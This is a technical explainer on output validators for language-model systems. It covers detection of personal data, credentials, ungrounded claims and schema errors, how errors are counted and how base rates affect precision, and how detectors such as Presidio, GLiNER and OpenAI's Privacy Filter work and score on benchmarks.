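# Output validators for privacy, secrets, grounding and structure in language-model systems

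## What output validators check and how their errors are counted

An output validator is a program that checks a language model's output and then passes, edits, rejects or flags it. Developers place validators between the model and the person or program that receives the output. Some validators look for personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII), which identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one. Others look for credentials, which are secrets that grant access, such as passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys. A groundedness check tests whether the supplied sources support every claim in an answer. A structure check compares the output with a schema, a formal description of the allowed fields, types and values.

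Companies need these checks largely because of how they use language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Anything in the prompt can then appear in the answer, including information the user should never see. The model can also add statements that are not in the passages.

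### One answer, four errors

Suppose an online shop runs its support assistant this way. A customer writes that a blender broke 40 days after delivery and asks for a refund. The system fetches the shop's refund policy, an old support ticket about a similar blender and an internal page about return labels. The model writes:

> I'm sorry about the blender. Faulty appliances qualify for a full refund within 60 days. We will call you on +1 202-555-0142 to arrange the pickup. To print a return label, use the access key AKIA… on our label page. For anything else, our helpline is +1 202-555-0100.

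It also produces an order record for the shop's refund program: `{"item": "blender", "quantity": "one"}`.

The number ending in 0142 belongs to a different customer, the one in the old ticket. The access key came from the internal page and opens part of the shop's cloud account. None of the passages contains the 60-day rule; the policy covers returns within 30 days and has no rule for faulty goods after that. The shop may well honour such a rule in practice, but the answer is still ungrounded because nothing the model received supports it. The refund program cannot use the record because it lacks an order number and gives the quantity as a word where the schema requires an integer.

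A content-safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless under a policy. Microsoft's, for instance, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each at one of four severity levels. Such a classifier would pass the blender answer, which is polite and harmless.

### Frameworks and cloud services

Several open-source libraries offer validators that developers can attach to almost any model. Guardrails AI supplies a Python library in which each field of a structured output can have its own validators. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* gives the example of a fast-food order in which each quantity must be between 1 and 10. NVIDIA's library, NeMo Guardrails, checks user inputs, retrieved passages, tool calls and model outputs. It also includes a fact-checking step for answers based on retrieved text. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists connections to outside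 personal-data detectors such as Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, alongside NVIDIA's own GLiNER-PII model. OpenAI's library groups moderation and jailbreak detection under content safety, PII detection under data protection, and hallucination detection under content quality, as listed in OpenAI's *Guardrails*.

The large cloud companies sell similar checks as services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes them in Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for sensitive information, "contextual grounding checks" against retrieved sources, and "automated reasoning checks" that test a response against logical rules. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the sensitive-information filter recognises many kinds of data, including phone numbers,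 passwords and AWS's own keys. It does not check the arguments that a model passes to a tool, so if the shop's assistant sent its order record as a tool call, the filter would miss a stranger's phone number in the record. Google's service is Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, its basic setting looks for a short list of items: credit card numbers, financial account numbers, two US identity and tax numbers, and Google Cloud credentials and API keys. A more advanced setting accepts custom detection rules. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers groundedness and PII checks as previews, though the groundedness check is available for models and not yet for agents. The PII check also covers Microsoft's Azure connection strings and storage keys.

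Product names don't reliably indicate what a check does. The term "guardrail" covers both validators and content-safety classifiers, and AWS lists its privacy and grounding checks under a title about harmful content.

### What a validator can do

After checking an output, a validator can take one of five actions. The products use different names for them, and few offer all five.

| Action | Effect on the blender answer | Names in the products |
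|---|---|---|
| Pass | The customer receives it unchanged | (default when no check fails) |
| Redact | A placeholder such as `{PHONE}` replaces the number | Mask (AWS), fix (Guardrails AI) |
| Block | The customer receives a fixed message or nothing | Block (AWS), annotate and block (Microsoft), inspect and block (Google Cloud), refrain (Guardrails AI) |
| Retry | The model writes the answer again | Reask (Guardrails AI) |
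| Flag for review | The answer goes out, and the system records the detection | Detect (AWS), annotate (Microsoft), inspect only (Google Cloud), no-op (Guardrails AI) |

Redaction suits the phone number because the rest of the sentence still makes sense without it. It does little for the order record, which is missing a field. A retry makes more sense there, and Guardrails AI automatically includes a description of the failed criterion in the retry prompt. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* also describes an action that repairs the output by rule, validates it again, and retries with the model only if the repaired output fails. For an ungrounded claim, the library's "fix" deletes the sentences that a validator flags as likely hallucinations. In the blender answer, that would remove the 60-day rule and leave the customer's refund question unanswered.

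Some products limit how a validator can respond when it detects personal data. When Microsoft's PII filter is set to block, a single phone number causes it to block the entire output. OpenAI's *Contains PII* recommends blocking at the output stage because masking works on user input but not on output. An output can also pass because the validator failed. OpenAI's groundedness check uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. If the judge returns malformed text, the check reports that it found nothing.

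### Counting errors

A detector sorts outputs into flagged and unflagged, and either verdict can be wrong. Four measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays low if either of the two is low.

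In a September 2026 tutorial, Rob Geada of Red Hat tested a set of hand-written text patterns meant to stop malicious prompts. The patterns had a precision of 0.87 but a recall of only 0.17. Their F1 score was 0.28, well below the ordinary average of 0.52. Geada also notes that a program that blocks everything scores 100% on a test made up only of dangerous prompts. A leak detector that blocks everything would likewise score 100% on a test made up only of leaks, so test sets need clean items too.

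Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide whether a detector mostly misses bad answers or mostly flags good ones. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a case from November 2023 in which two OpenAI models each judged 100 grounded and 100 ungrounded answers. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was 80.5% accurate and gpt-3.5-turbo was 82.5% accurate. But the first caught 69% of the ungrounded answers with a false-alarm rate of 8%, while the second caught 89% with a false-alarm rate of 24%. A system that blocked every flagged answer would therefore miss fewer ungrounded answers with gpt-3.5-turbo, but would block three times as many grounded ones.

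Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold, the score at which the validator switches from passing an output to acting on it. A stricter setting catches more errors but raises more false alarms. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* recommends starting at a confidence of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors. NVIDIA also uses 0.7 for AlignScore, a small model that rates how well an answer matches its evidence, but the two thresholds are not comparable. AlignScore measures support, so the validator acts when the score falls below 0.7, whereas OpenAI's score measures confidence that something is wrong.

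### Why rare errors lower precision

Suppose the shop's assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs and 0.5% of them leak something. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Leaking outputs | Clean outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,750 ÷ 14,700, or about 32%. The validator catches nearly all the leaks and wrongly flags only one percent of clean outputs, but clean outputs are so much more common that about two flags in three are wrong. If the shop blocks every flagged output, it withholds 9,950 harmless replies. If a person reviews every flag at one minute each, the review takes 245 hours.

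Raising recall would barely improve precision. A detector that caught all 5,000 leaks at the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision of 33%. To reach 90% precision while keeping recall at 95%, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of outputs that really contain the error (the base rate),

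precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Test sets often contain equal numbers of bad and clean items, and at *p* = 0.5 the shop's detector has a precision of 99%. A published precision therefore means little without the share of bad items in the test set. OpenAI tested its groundedness check on 300 statements about company filings, and the filings contradicted or failed to support exactly half of them. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, precision was 0.789 at a recall of 0.95, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 25%. If only 5% of statements were unsupported, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 16%.

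The effect also appears in measured results. A guide to NeMo Guardrails hosted on Mintlify gives figures for one harm check on two public test sets. Precision was 0.47 on the set where 31.1% of the items were harmful and 0.16 on the set where 7.2% were. Recall was similar on both (0.88 and 0.85), and the false-alarm rate implied by the figures was lower on the second set, about 35% against 45%, despite its worse precision.

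### Whole outputs and spans

The calculation above counts whole outputs as either leaking or not. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* also uses whole items, each labeled true or false for each check. Many detectors return finer results called spans, which are stretches of text with a start and an end. Presidio returns spans for personal data, and Microsoft's groundedness check can return them for unsupported passages.

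Evaluators can score spans strictly or leniently. Under exact-span scoring, a flag counts only if it starts and ends where the human label does; otherwise it produces two errors, a miss and a wrong flag. Overlapping-span scoring gives credit if the flag and the label share some text, though evaluators differ on how much they must share. In the blender answer, the label covers the other customer's number, `+1 202-555-0142`, and a detector might flag any of the following:

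| Flagged text | Whole output | Exact span | Overlapping span | Left visible after redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+1 202-555-0142` | Correct | Correct | Correct | Nothing |
| `202-555-0142` | Correct | Miss and wrong flag | Correct | The country code |
| `202-555` | Correct | Miss and wrong flag | Correct | The country code and last four digits |
| `+1 202-555-0100` (the helpline) | Correct | Miss and wrong flag | Miss and wrong flag | The customer's entire number |

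Whole-output scoring gives the detector credit even when it flags the shop's own helpline and misses the leak. This does no harm if the validator blocks the whole reply, but it matters a great deal if the validator redacts only the flagged text, because the leak remains. Exact scoring is too strict, since it counts a flag that omits only a harmless country code as a complete miss. Even a one-character error can make a flag fail. For example, a LiteLLM tutorial prints a sample Presidio result for the sentence "My email is john.doe@example.com", with the address starting at position 12 and ending at 33. The sentence is only 32 characters long, so exact scoring would reject a flag that any reader would accept.

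Researchers who score by span usually report precision, recall and F1 rather than a false-alarm rate, because a text has no fixed number of clean spans to divide by. Figures from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* applies a stricter rule to its own collection of results, treating two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

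How much the methods can differ depends on how many spans an output contains. If a detector finds 95% of spans and its misses are independent, it will find at least one number in 99.99% of replies that contain three phone numbers, so a validator that blocks will stop nearly all of them. The detector will find all three numbers in only 86% of these replies, so a validator that redacts will leave at least one number visible in about one reply in seven.

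## How personal data is found in text

Personal-data detectors take text and return spans, each with a type and usually a score. They differ mainly in how much of the surrounding text they use. A phone-number pattern matches only the characters of the number itself, while a large language model can use a whole document.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the shape of a string, such as sixteen digits with optional spaces. It matches all text with that shape. This works well for email addresses, because few other strings look like them, but less well for payment card numbers, because parcel tracking numbers and serial numbers can also have sixteen digits.

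Card numbers have a built-in check that removes most of these false alarms. The Luhn algorithm starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number developers use for testing, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight digits add 8, so the sum is 30 and the number is valid. If the last digit were a 2, the sum would be 31 and the check would fail.

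Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one final digit brings the sum to a multiple of 10, so one random digit string in ten passes. If the blender shop's assistant quoted 100,000 random sixteen-digit tracking numbers, a card detector with a Luhn check would still flag about 10,000 of them. Other checksums have the same weakness. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal data in prompts before they leave the user's device. The program checks nine-digit US bank routing numbers with a different formula, which about 10% of random nine-digit strings also satisfy.

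Patterns can also interfere with each other. Jathanna's program looks for routing numbers before five-digit ZIP codes, since the ZIP pattern might otherwise match part of a longer number. The program then masks the characters each pattern matches so that later patterns can't match them again.

Some rules also require a related word nearby. Jathanna's pattern for driver's licences matches only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule with two levels of confidence. A matching pattern and a valid checksum give low confidence, while high confidence also requires a card-related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters.

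Phone numbers have no check digit, so in the blender answer a pattern would flag both the other customer's number and the shop's public helpline. It would miss either number if the model wrote the digits as words. People's names have no fixed format, so no pattern can cover them all.

### Named-entity recognition and context words

Named-entity recognition (NER) marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. An NER model learns from labelled sentences and uses neighbouring words to identify and classify names. For example, "Morgan" is probably a person in "Morgan called about the blender" and a car in "She drives a Morgan".

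Presidio combines NER with patterns. According to Microsoft, a language-processing engine such as spaCy first analyses the text. An analyzer then runs a set of programs called recognizers, which search the text, and collects their results. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the detection method for each type of data. Credit card numbers are detected with a pattern and a checksum, US Social Security numbers with a pattern and context words, and people's names with custom logic and context words. Developers can add their own recognizers and supply an allow list of terms that Presidio should never flag. The blender shop could put its helpline number on that list.

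Context words raise the score of a weak match. Microsoft's *Example 6* uses the sentence "My zip code is 90210". A five-digit pattern matches the number, but the match scores only 0.01 because many harmless numbers also have five digits. Presidio then compares the recognizer's context words, "zip" and "zipcode", with the dictionary forms of the words around the number. It finds "zip", adds 0.35, and raises the resulting 0.36 to a minimum of 0.4. If a developer sets the increase to 0.45, the score is 0.46. Context can also come from outside the text, such as the name of the database column that held it.

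The method is simple but can easily produce false matches. "The zip on coat 90210 is stuck" would get the same score as the real ZIP code because it contains the same word and digits. Results also depend on the threshold, since a validator that acts only on scores above 0.5 would ignore the real ZIP code even with its context word.

A more basic limitation of NER is that a name isn't always personal data. Jathanna contrasts "give me the tax benefits of Wyoming", where the state is just the topic, with "Revanth lives in Wyoming", where it describes a person. Jathanna's program drops place names that occur only in phrases such as "what is" or "tell me about". It also ignores 30 short strings, including "Dr", "Mon" and "GMT", because spaCy often mistakes them for names.

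A confidence score from named-entity recognition (NER) does not always reflect how likely a detection is to be correct. Jathanna's program assigns a fixed score by entity type when spaCy gives no probability, such as 0.88 for people and 0.74 for geographical features. It accepts detections that score 0.85 or above and sends borderline ones to a second model. Any person detected without a probability therefore skips the second check, even if the detection is wrong.

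Named-entity recognition (NER) found much that patterns missed. On Jathanna's own test queries, patterns alone reached an F1 of 65%, and adding spaCy's NER raised it by 31.5 percentage points. These figures are probably too high, since Jathanna chose the thresholds using the same queries.

### Labels written in ordinary language

A conventional NER model has a fixed set of labels. If it was trained on "person", "place" and "organisation", a developer who wants to detect passport numbers has to retrain it. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by making the labels part of the input.

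The developer writes labels such as "person" or "passport number", and the software places them in front of the text. An encoder, a language model that uses context on both sides of each word, converts every label and every word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A small network then combines the vectors of a span's first and last words into a single vector, **s**. Another network produces a vector **q** for each label. The score for a span and a label is

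score = σ(**s** · **q**),

where the dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. GLiNER considers every span of up to twelve words. A 100-word reply has 1,134 such spans, so five labels require 5,670 scores, all of which the model computes in parallel.

GLiNER discards spans that score 0.5 or below. It then keeps the highest-scoring span, drops any others that overlap it, and repeats with the remaining spans until none are left. If "Ben Morgan" scores 0.93 as a person and "Morgan" scores 0.71, only the full name is kept. Another setting keeps spans that lie entirely inside others.

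Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, trained a later version on 4,910 synthetic texts in seven languages, covering 42 types of personal data and credentials. The model can label nested spans, such as a sensitive web address and an access token inside it, so the validator can remove either the whole address or just the token. Its main weakness is that it sometimes mistakes common nouns, companies or products for people's names. Its standard labels include only one for phone numbers, so both numbers in the blender answer would get the same label.

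Processing the labels with every text takes time. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares this approach with a version that encodes labels separately, so a system can compute their vectors once and reuse them. On a Russian-language test, the version with separate encoding was worse at finding names, with an F1 of 63.7% against 74.6% before any clean-up of the spans.

Their test also shows that a detector can score badly because its span boundaries differ from the test's. The joint model's F1 on addresses was 0.5% because it had mostly found the city, street and flat number separately, while the test counted only a single span for the whole address as correct. Merging the pieces in software raised F1 to 65.9%. But post-processing cut the F1 on names from 83.1% to 52.3% for a larger model in the same family. Minko and colleagues use these models mainly for names and addresses,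 and use rules to find phone numbers, card numbers and other structured data.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A token classifier assigns a label to every token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026, with weights anyone can download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI made it from a generative model.

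To build Privacy Filter, OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token. It then replaced the model's final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores privacy labels. It also changed the attention mask, the rule for which tokens can influence each other, so that a token can draw on the text after it and not only the text before it, as in a generative model. This lets the model use the final words of "442 222 47571 is my home landline number" to label the number. OpenAI then trained the converted model on labelled public and synthetic text. The finished model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, and it can run on a laptop.

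Privacy Filter has eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `private_person` | Names of private people, and usernames that identify them |
| `private_address` | Addresses and specific locations linked to a private person |
| `private_email` | Personal email addresses |
| `private_phone` | Phone numbers of private people |
| `private_url` | Web and IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience |
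| `private_date` | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
| `account_number` | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| `secret` | Passwords, API keys and other credentials |

Each of the eight categories has four labels, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it, or forms a whole span by itself. A single "outside" label marks every other token. That makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels, and the model produces a score for each one at every token.

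Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but within each layer a token can attend only to itself and the 128 tokens on either side, a window of 257. Information from farther away can affect a decision only indirectly, by passing through the model's eight layers.

#### Decoding the whole sequence

The obvious way to turn the scores into spans is to take the best label for each token. The trouble is that labels chosen separately can contradict each other. Suppose that the text is "Call Ben Morgan today", that each word is one token, and that the model gives these probabilities for the name (the other two words are clearly outside):

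| Token | Whole span | Begins span | Ends span | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Morgan | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The best label for "Ben" is "whole span", and the best for "Morgan" is "ends span". These labels conflict because "Morgan" would end a span that never began. If the software ignores the "ends span" label, it redacts "Ben" and leaves the surname visible.

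A sequence decoder instead compares complete label sequences and rules out impossible ones. The sequence "begins, ends" has a probability of 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315, compared with 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for two separate one-word names and 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 for "Ben" alone. The decoder therefore picks "begins, ends" and flags "Ben Morgan" as one name, even though "begins" wasn't the most likely label for "Ben".

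Checking every sequence of labels would take too long, since even four tokens with 33 possible labels each have over a million combinations. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text one token at a time. For each label the current token could have, it keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in that label. At the end of the text, it picks the best remaining sequence and traces it back to the start. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

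Developers can adjust six biases that make the decoder more or less likely to stay outside a span, start one, continue it, end it, or go straight from one span to the next. Suppose the word "Ruiz" has a 0.6 probability of being outside a span and a 0.4 probability of being a one-word name. The decoder would normally leave it unflagged. A bias that doubles the weight of starting a span raises the name's score from 0.4 to 0.8, so the decoder flags it. This increases recall, but the same setting would also flag a product name with the same scores.

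#### Where Privacy Filter breaks

OpenAI (2026) tested how much the model depends on a clue such as "this is my home landline number". It created about 1,200 short English examples with the clue before the personal data, about as many with the clue after it, and 1,200 with no clue. Recall was as follows:

| Data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
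| Phone numbers | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Dates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Postal addresses | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| All eight categories | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

An email address is recognizable by its format, while a bare phone number is just a string of digits. The gap between the first two columns is more surprising for a model that can use context on both sides. One possible reason is that it started as a generative model, which learned only from the text before each word. Outputs often contain bare values, for instance in a table or a JSON record, so it makes sense to run pattern matching alongside a model like this.

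Personal data is even harder to detect when the clue that identifies it is far away in the text. In another test, a speaker says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later gives the number under that name. Privacy Filter missed the number more often as the distance between the two statements grew.

Odd formatting caused both misses and false alarms. When digits appeared as words, recall was 0.67. When the text spelled out letters with the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 0.27, probably because "Charlie" and "Oscar" are also names. In one example, line breaks split a LinkedIn profile address, and the model flagged two pieces as people. The example sets were small (115 examples for the phonetic alphabet) and synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the kinds of error.

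The categories can also be a poor fit. The model's designers meant it to leave public information alone, which in the blender answer would mean flagging the customer's number but not the helpline. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In a business email shown in OpenAI's launch post, the filter has masked the date of a product launch as a private date. Developers can't change the categories without further training. *RedactionBench* (2026), a comparison of redaction tools, classes Privacy Filter as a closed-vocabulary model because its final layer fixes the labels. OpenAI has trained a version for its own use that has separate labels for private and public addresses.

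The blender answer includes the sentence "We will call you on +1 202-555-0142", and nothing in it shows that the number belongs to somebody else. The sentence would be harmless if the number were the customer's own. No amount of training would solve this problem, because the shop would have to compare the number with the customer's account to tell the difference.

### Language models prompted to list personal data

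A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to find personal data. The prompt can describe the policy in full, including exceptions such as "ignore the company's own contact details", and the model can use the entire document. Presidio can now do this by sending text to a model on the developer's own machine or in Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *presidio-analyzer 2.2.362*.

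The difficulty is getting from the model's answer back to the text. A token classifier attaches its labels to the input directly, but a generative model just writes more text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the usual workarounds into three groups. For the sentence "We will call Ben Morgan." they look like this:

| Method | What the model writes | What can go wrong |
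|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `We will call <person>Ben Morgan</person>.` | The copy differs from the original |
| Indexing | `person: 13–23` | The model miscounts |
| Matching | `{"type": "person", "text": "Ben Morgan"}` | The string isn't in the text, or occurs more than once |

Language models are unreliable at copying text exactly because they tend to correct typos, capital letters and even factual mistakes. They are also unreliable at counting character positions, since they process tokens and have no direct access to those positions. Tagging personal data within a long text is slow as well, because the model has to write out the whole input again to mark one name.

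Matching takes less compute, and Uppala (2026) used it to test GPT-4o in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. The prompt asked for a JSON list of exact strings, and a program searched the original text for each one. Suppose a model finds the other customer's number in the blender answer but returns it as "+1 (202) 555-0142", with brackets that the original lacks. The search finds nothing, so a validator that redacts only what it can locate lets the number through. The validator could instead block the answer when a search fails. In Uppala's test on medical text, GPT-4o found more of the personal data than Privacy Filter did (recall of 0.95 against 0.82). It did worse than Privacy Filter on synthetic text full of structured data, where Uppala reports that it often missed the exact boundaries.

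Semin and colleagues propose a remedy, LogitMatch, which is a form of constrained decoding. When the model starts to write a matched string, the decoder allows only tokens that occur in the input. After the first token, the model can only continue copying from that place or close the quotation, so it can't, for example, add brackets to a phone number. Because the method changes the scores of possible next tokens, it needs a model that runs on the developer's own hardware. In tests on names, grammatical errors, translation errors and an artificial search task, tagging was the most robust method overall. Matching came close with fewer tokens, and LogitMatch removed the copying errors that matching made.

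LogitMatch doesn't determine which occurrence of a repeated string the model's output refers to. This is often a minor issue for redaction, because the validator can hide every occurrence. *FiNERweb* (2025), a project that labels names in many languages, uses a search that marks every exact match of each string. Used for redaction, this search would hide a customer's name everywhere it appears. But it matches characters rather than whole words, so if the name were "Ann", it would also hide the first three letters of "Annual".

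Prompted extraction costs more per output than a small detector, but developers can use it once to label training data for such a detector. OpenAI had a model from its GPT-5 family label public texts that lacked complete annotations, and trained Privacy Filter on the results. The model labeled the texts in two formats, as JSON with positions and as tags inserted in the text, to guard against the weaknesses of either format. OpenAI ran each format at two levels of reasoning effort. ChatGPT labeled GLiNER's original training data in a similar way.

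### Filtering by surprise

The detectors described so far look for text that resembles known kinds of personal data. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, October 2026) tested a different signal, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. A private account number is close to random for a model that never trained on it, so each digit should be hard to predict.

The method needs a reference model that hasn't trained on the private data. It divides the text into short, often overlapping windows, such as four tokens, and computes the average surprise of each:

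surprise = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the window. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 0.69. If it gives each a probability of 0.001, the surprise is 6.9. The method masks windows at or above a threshold. It can also require several overlapping windows to agree, and it can mask every repetition of a masked string.

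Tyagi and colleagues designed this mainly for training data, where masking means that the model doesn't learn to predict the hidden tokens but can still use them as context. They planted a hundred synthetic private values in code and fine-tuned a model on it. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and let it guess the rest 128 times. Without masking, the model recovered 66.3% of the values at least approximately. With the strictest masking, it recovered 2.3% and still performed well on the coding tasks. Masking the same number of tokens at random left the recovery rate at 66% or higher, and Privacy Filter also did little to reduce it.

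An output validator has a harder job, because every harmless phrase it removes is missing from the answer. Tyagi and colleagues also tested this use, by deleting the surprising text. On PIIBench, a collection with 82 types of personal information, the basic method had an F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.33 for Privacy Filter and 0.79 for a model fine-tuned for the task. On credentials in code, it beat two rule-based scanners but not Privacy Filter.

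The PIIBench test also casts some doubt on Privacy Filter's default settings. Bypassing its decoder and applying a tuned threshold to the token scores raised its F1 from 0.33 to 0.51, which shows how much a detector can gain from tuning on data like the text it will process. The decoder may still be useful for redaction, because the test scored individual characters and so penalized broken-up spans only slightly.

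Surprise works poorly on general text because it measures how unlikely text is, not how private it is. The reference model can assign a new product code or an unusual phrase as low a probability as an account number, and it may assign a high probability to a sensitive email address that appears in public datasets. The method did better with code, where most of the text is predictable and a private value stands out.

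## How accurate personal-data detectors are

The published scores for a single detector can differ so much that they seem to describe different programs. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.96 on one test and only a little over 0.5 on two others:

| Test | Text | What the score counts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Synthetic documents in six languages | Tokens | 0.960 |
| SPY | Legal questions and medical consultations with invented personal data | Tokens | 0.545 |
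| REDACT | Synthetic records in 25 languages | Overlapping spans | 0.512 |

The first two figures come from the model card by de Bourcy and colleagues, and the third comes from *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). All three tests used the released model without tuning. They differed in the scoring rule, the definition of personal data, the languages and the kind of text, and each difference accounts for some of the gap.

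### Five detectors on REDACT

Vats and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published REDACT in June 2026 to find out which conditions make detectors fail. A language model wrote 13,427 records, such as emails, support tickets and log entries, with 324,078 labelled mentions of 51 types of personal data. The records vary in nine ways, including language, format, length and density of personal data. Covering every combination would have taken 10.9 million records, so the researchers planned a smaller set in which every pair of values, such as Hindi and log entry, would occur at least once. The finished set contains 98.2% of these pairs.

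They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language:

| Detector | F1, overlapping spans | F1, exact spans | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive group covers religion, ethnicity, political party, union membership, sexual orientation, health, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these mentions, compared with 23% of the least sensitive ones, such as cities and job titles. The other four detectors did best on the most sensitive group. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as the last four digits of an identity number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

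Some of these recall figures are probably too high. Privacy Filter has no category for religion or health, and Vats and colleagues note that much of its 0.57 recall came from its broad labels for account and ID numbers. The language models may have benefited from synthetic text that states sensitive facts plainly, as in "Religion: Catholic". Their prompts also included worked examples and a guide to the EU's special categories of data. Privacy Filter can't take instructions like that, so part of the language models' lead comes from being told which kinds of data the test covered.

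The sensitivity levels are uncertain. Two people checked 510 of the labels and agreed on sensitivity 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Privacy Filter's F1 on REDACT falls from 0.512 with overlap scoring to 0.171 with exact-span scoring, while the other detectors lose only 0.03 to 0.05. This drop takes Privacy Filter from well ahead of GLiNER to well behind it.

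One likely reason is how REDACT labels names. It counts "Ben Morgan" as three entities: a full name, a first name and a surname. Privacy Filter normally returns one span for the whole name, which can exactly match at most one of the three. Redacting that span would still hide the whole name, so the exact-match score makes the detector look much worse than it would be in use.

The figures above pool all mentions, so common types count for more. When Vats and colleagues weighted all 51 types equally, Privacy Filter's overlap F1 dropped to 0.254, because its eight categories can't represent many of the rarer types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 0.619.

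The same effect appears when one model is tested on one collection of texts, SPY. OpenAI reported a token F1 of 0.545. Uppala required exact character positions and got 0.464 on the medical texts and 0.453 on the legal ones. Zaratiana and colleagues required both the right positions and the right type, and got 0.386 and 0.360. Zaratiana's team used only 100 documents of each kind, so sampling may explain some of the difference.

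The scoring rule can't explain the largest gap, however. OpenAI counted tokens on both datasets, and F1 still fell from 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k to 0.545 on SPY. Switching from tokens to exact spans on PII-Masking-300k lowered F1 only to 0.926.

### What counts as personal data

SPY's labels cover only the person who wrote the text. If a patient writes "I'm Ben Morgan and my doctor is Ana Ruiz", SPY labels only the patient's name. Privacy Filter would flag both names, since both are private people, and the test would count the doctor's name as a false alarm. The model's scores on SPY, 0.795 for recall but only 0.414 for precision, are consistent with such false alarms.

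Researchers call the rules for what to label a label policy, and a detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on it. Suppose one detector flags both phone numbers in the blender answer, the other customer's and the shop's public helpline, while another flags only the customer's. If the policy covers all phone numbers, the first detector is perfect and the second has a recall of 50%. If it covers only private numbers, the second is perfect and the first has a precision of 50%.

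Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured this effect on a larger scale. The two Cisco researchers wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel two public test sets, one of them a newer collection from AI4Privacy, the group behind PII-Masking-300k. For card, passport, driver's licence, Social Security and tax numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. A typical case is "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which AI4Privacy labels as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A word naming the type of data, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive under both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those positive only under the original labels.

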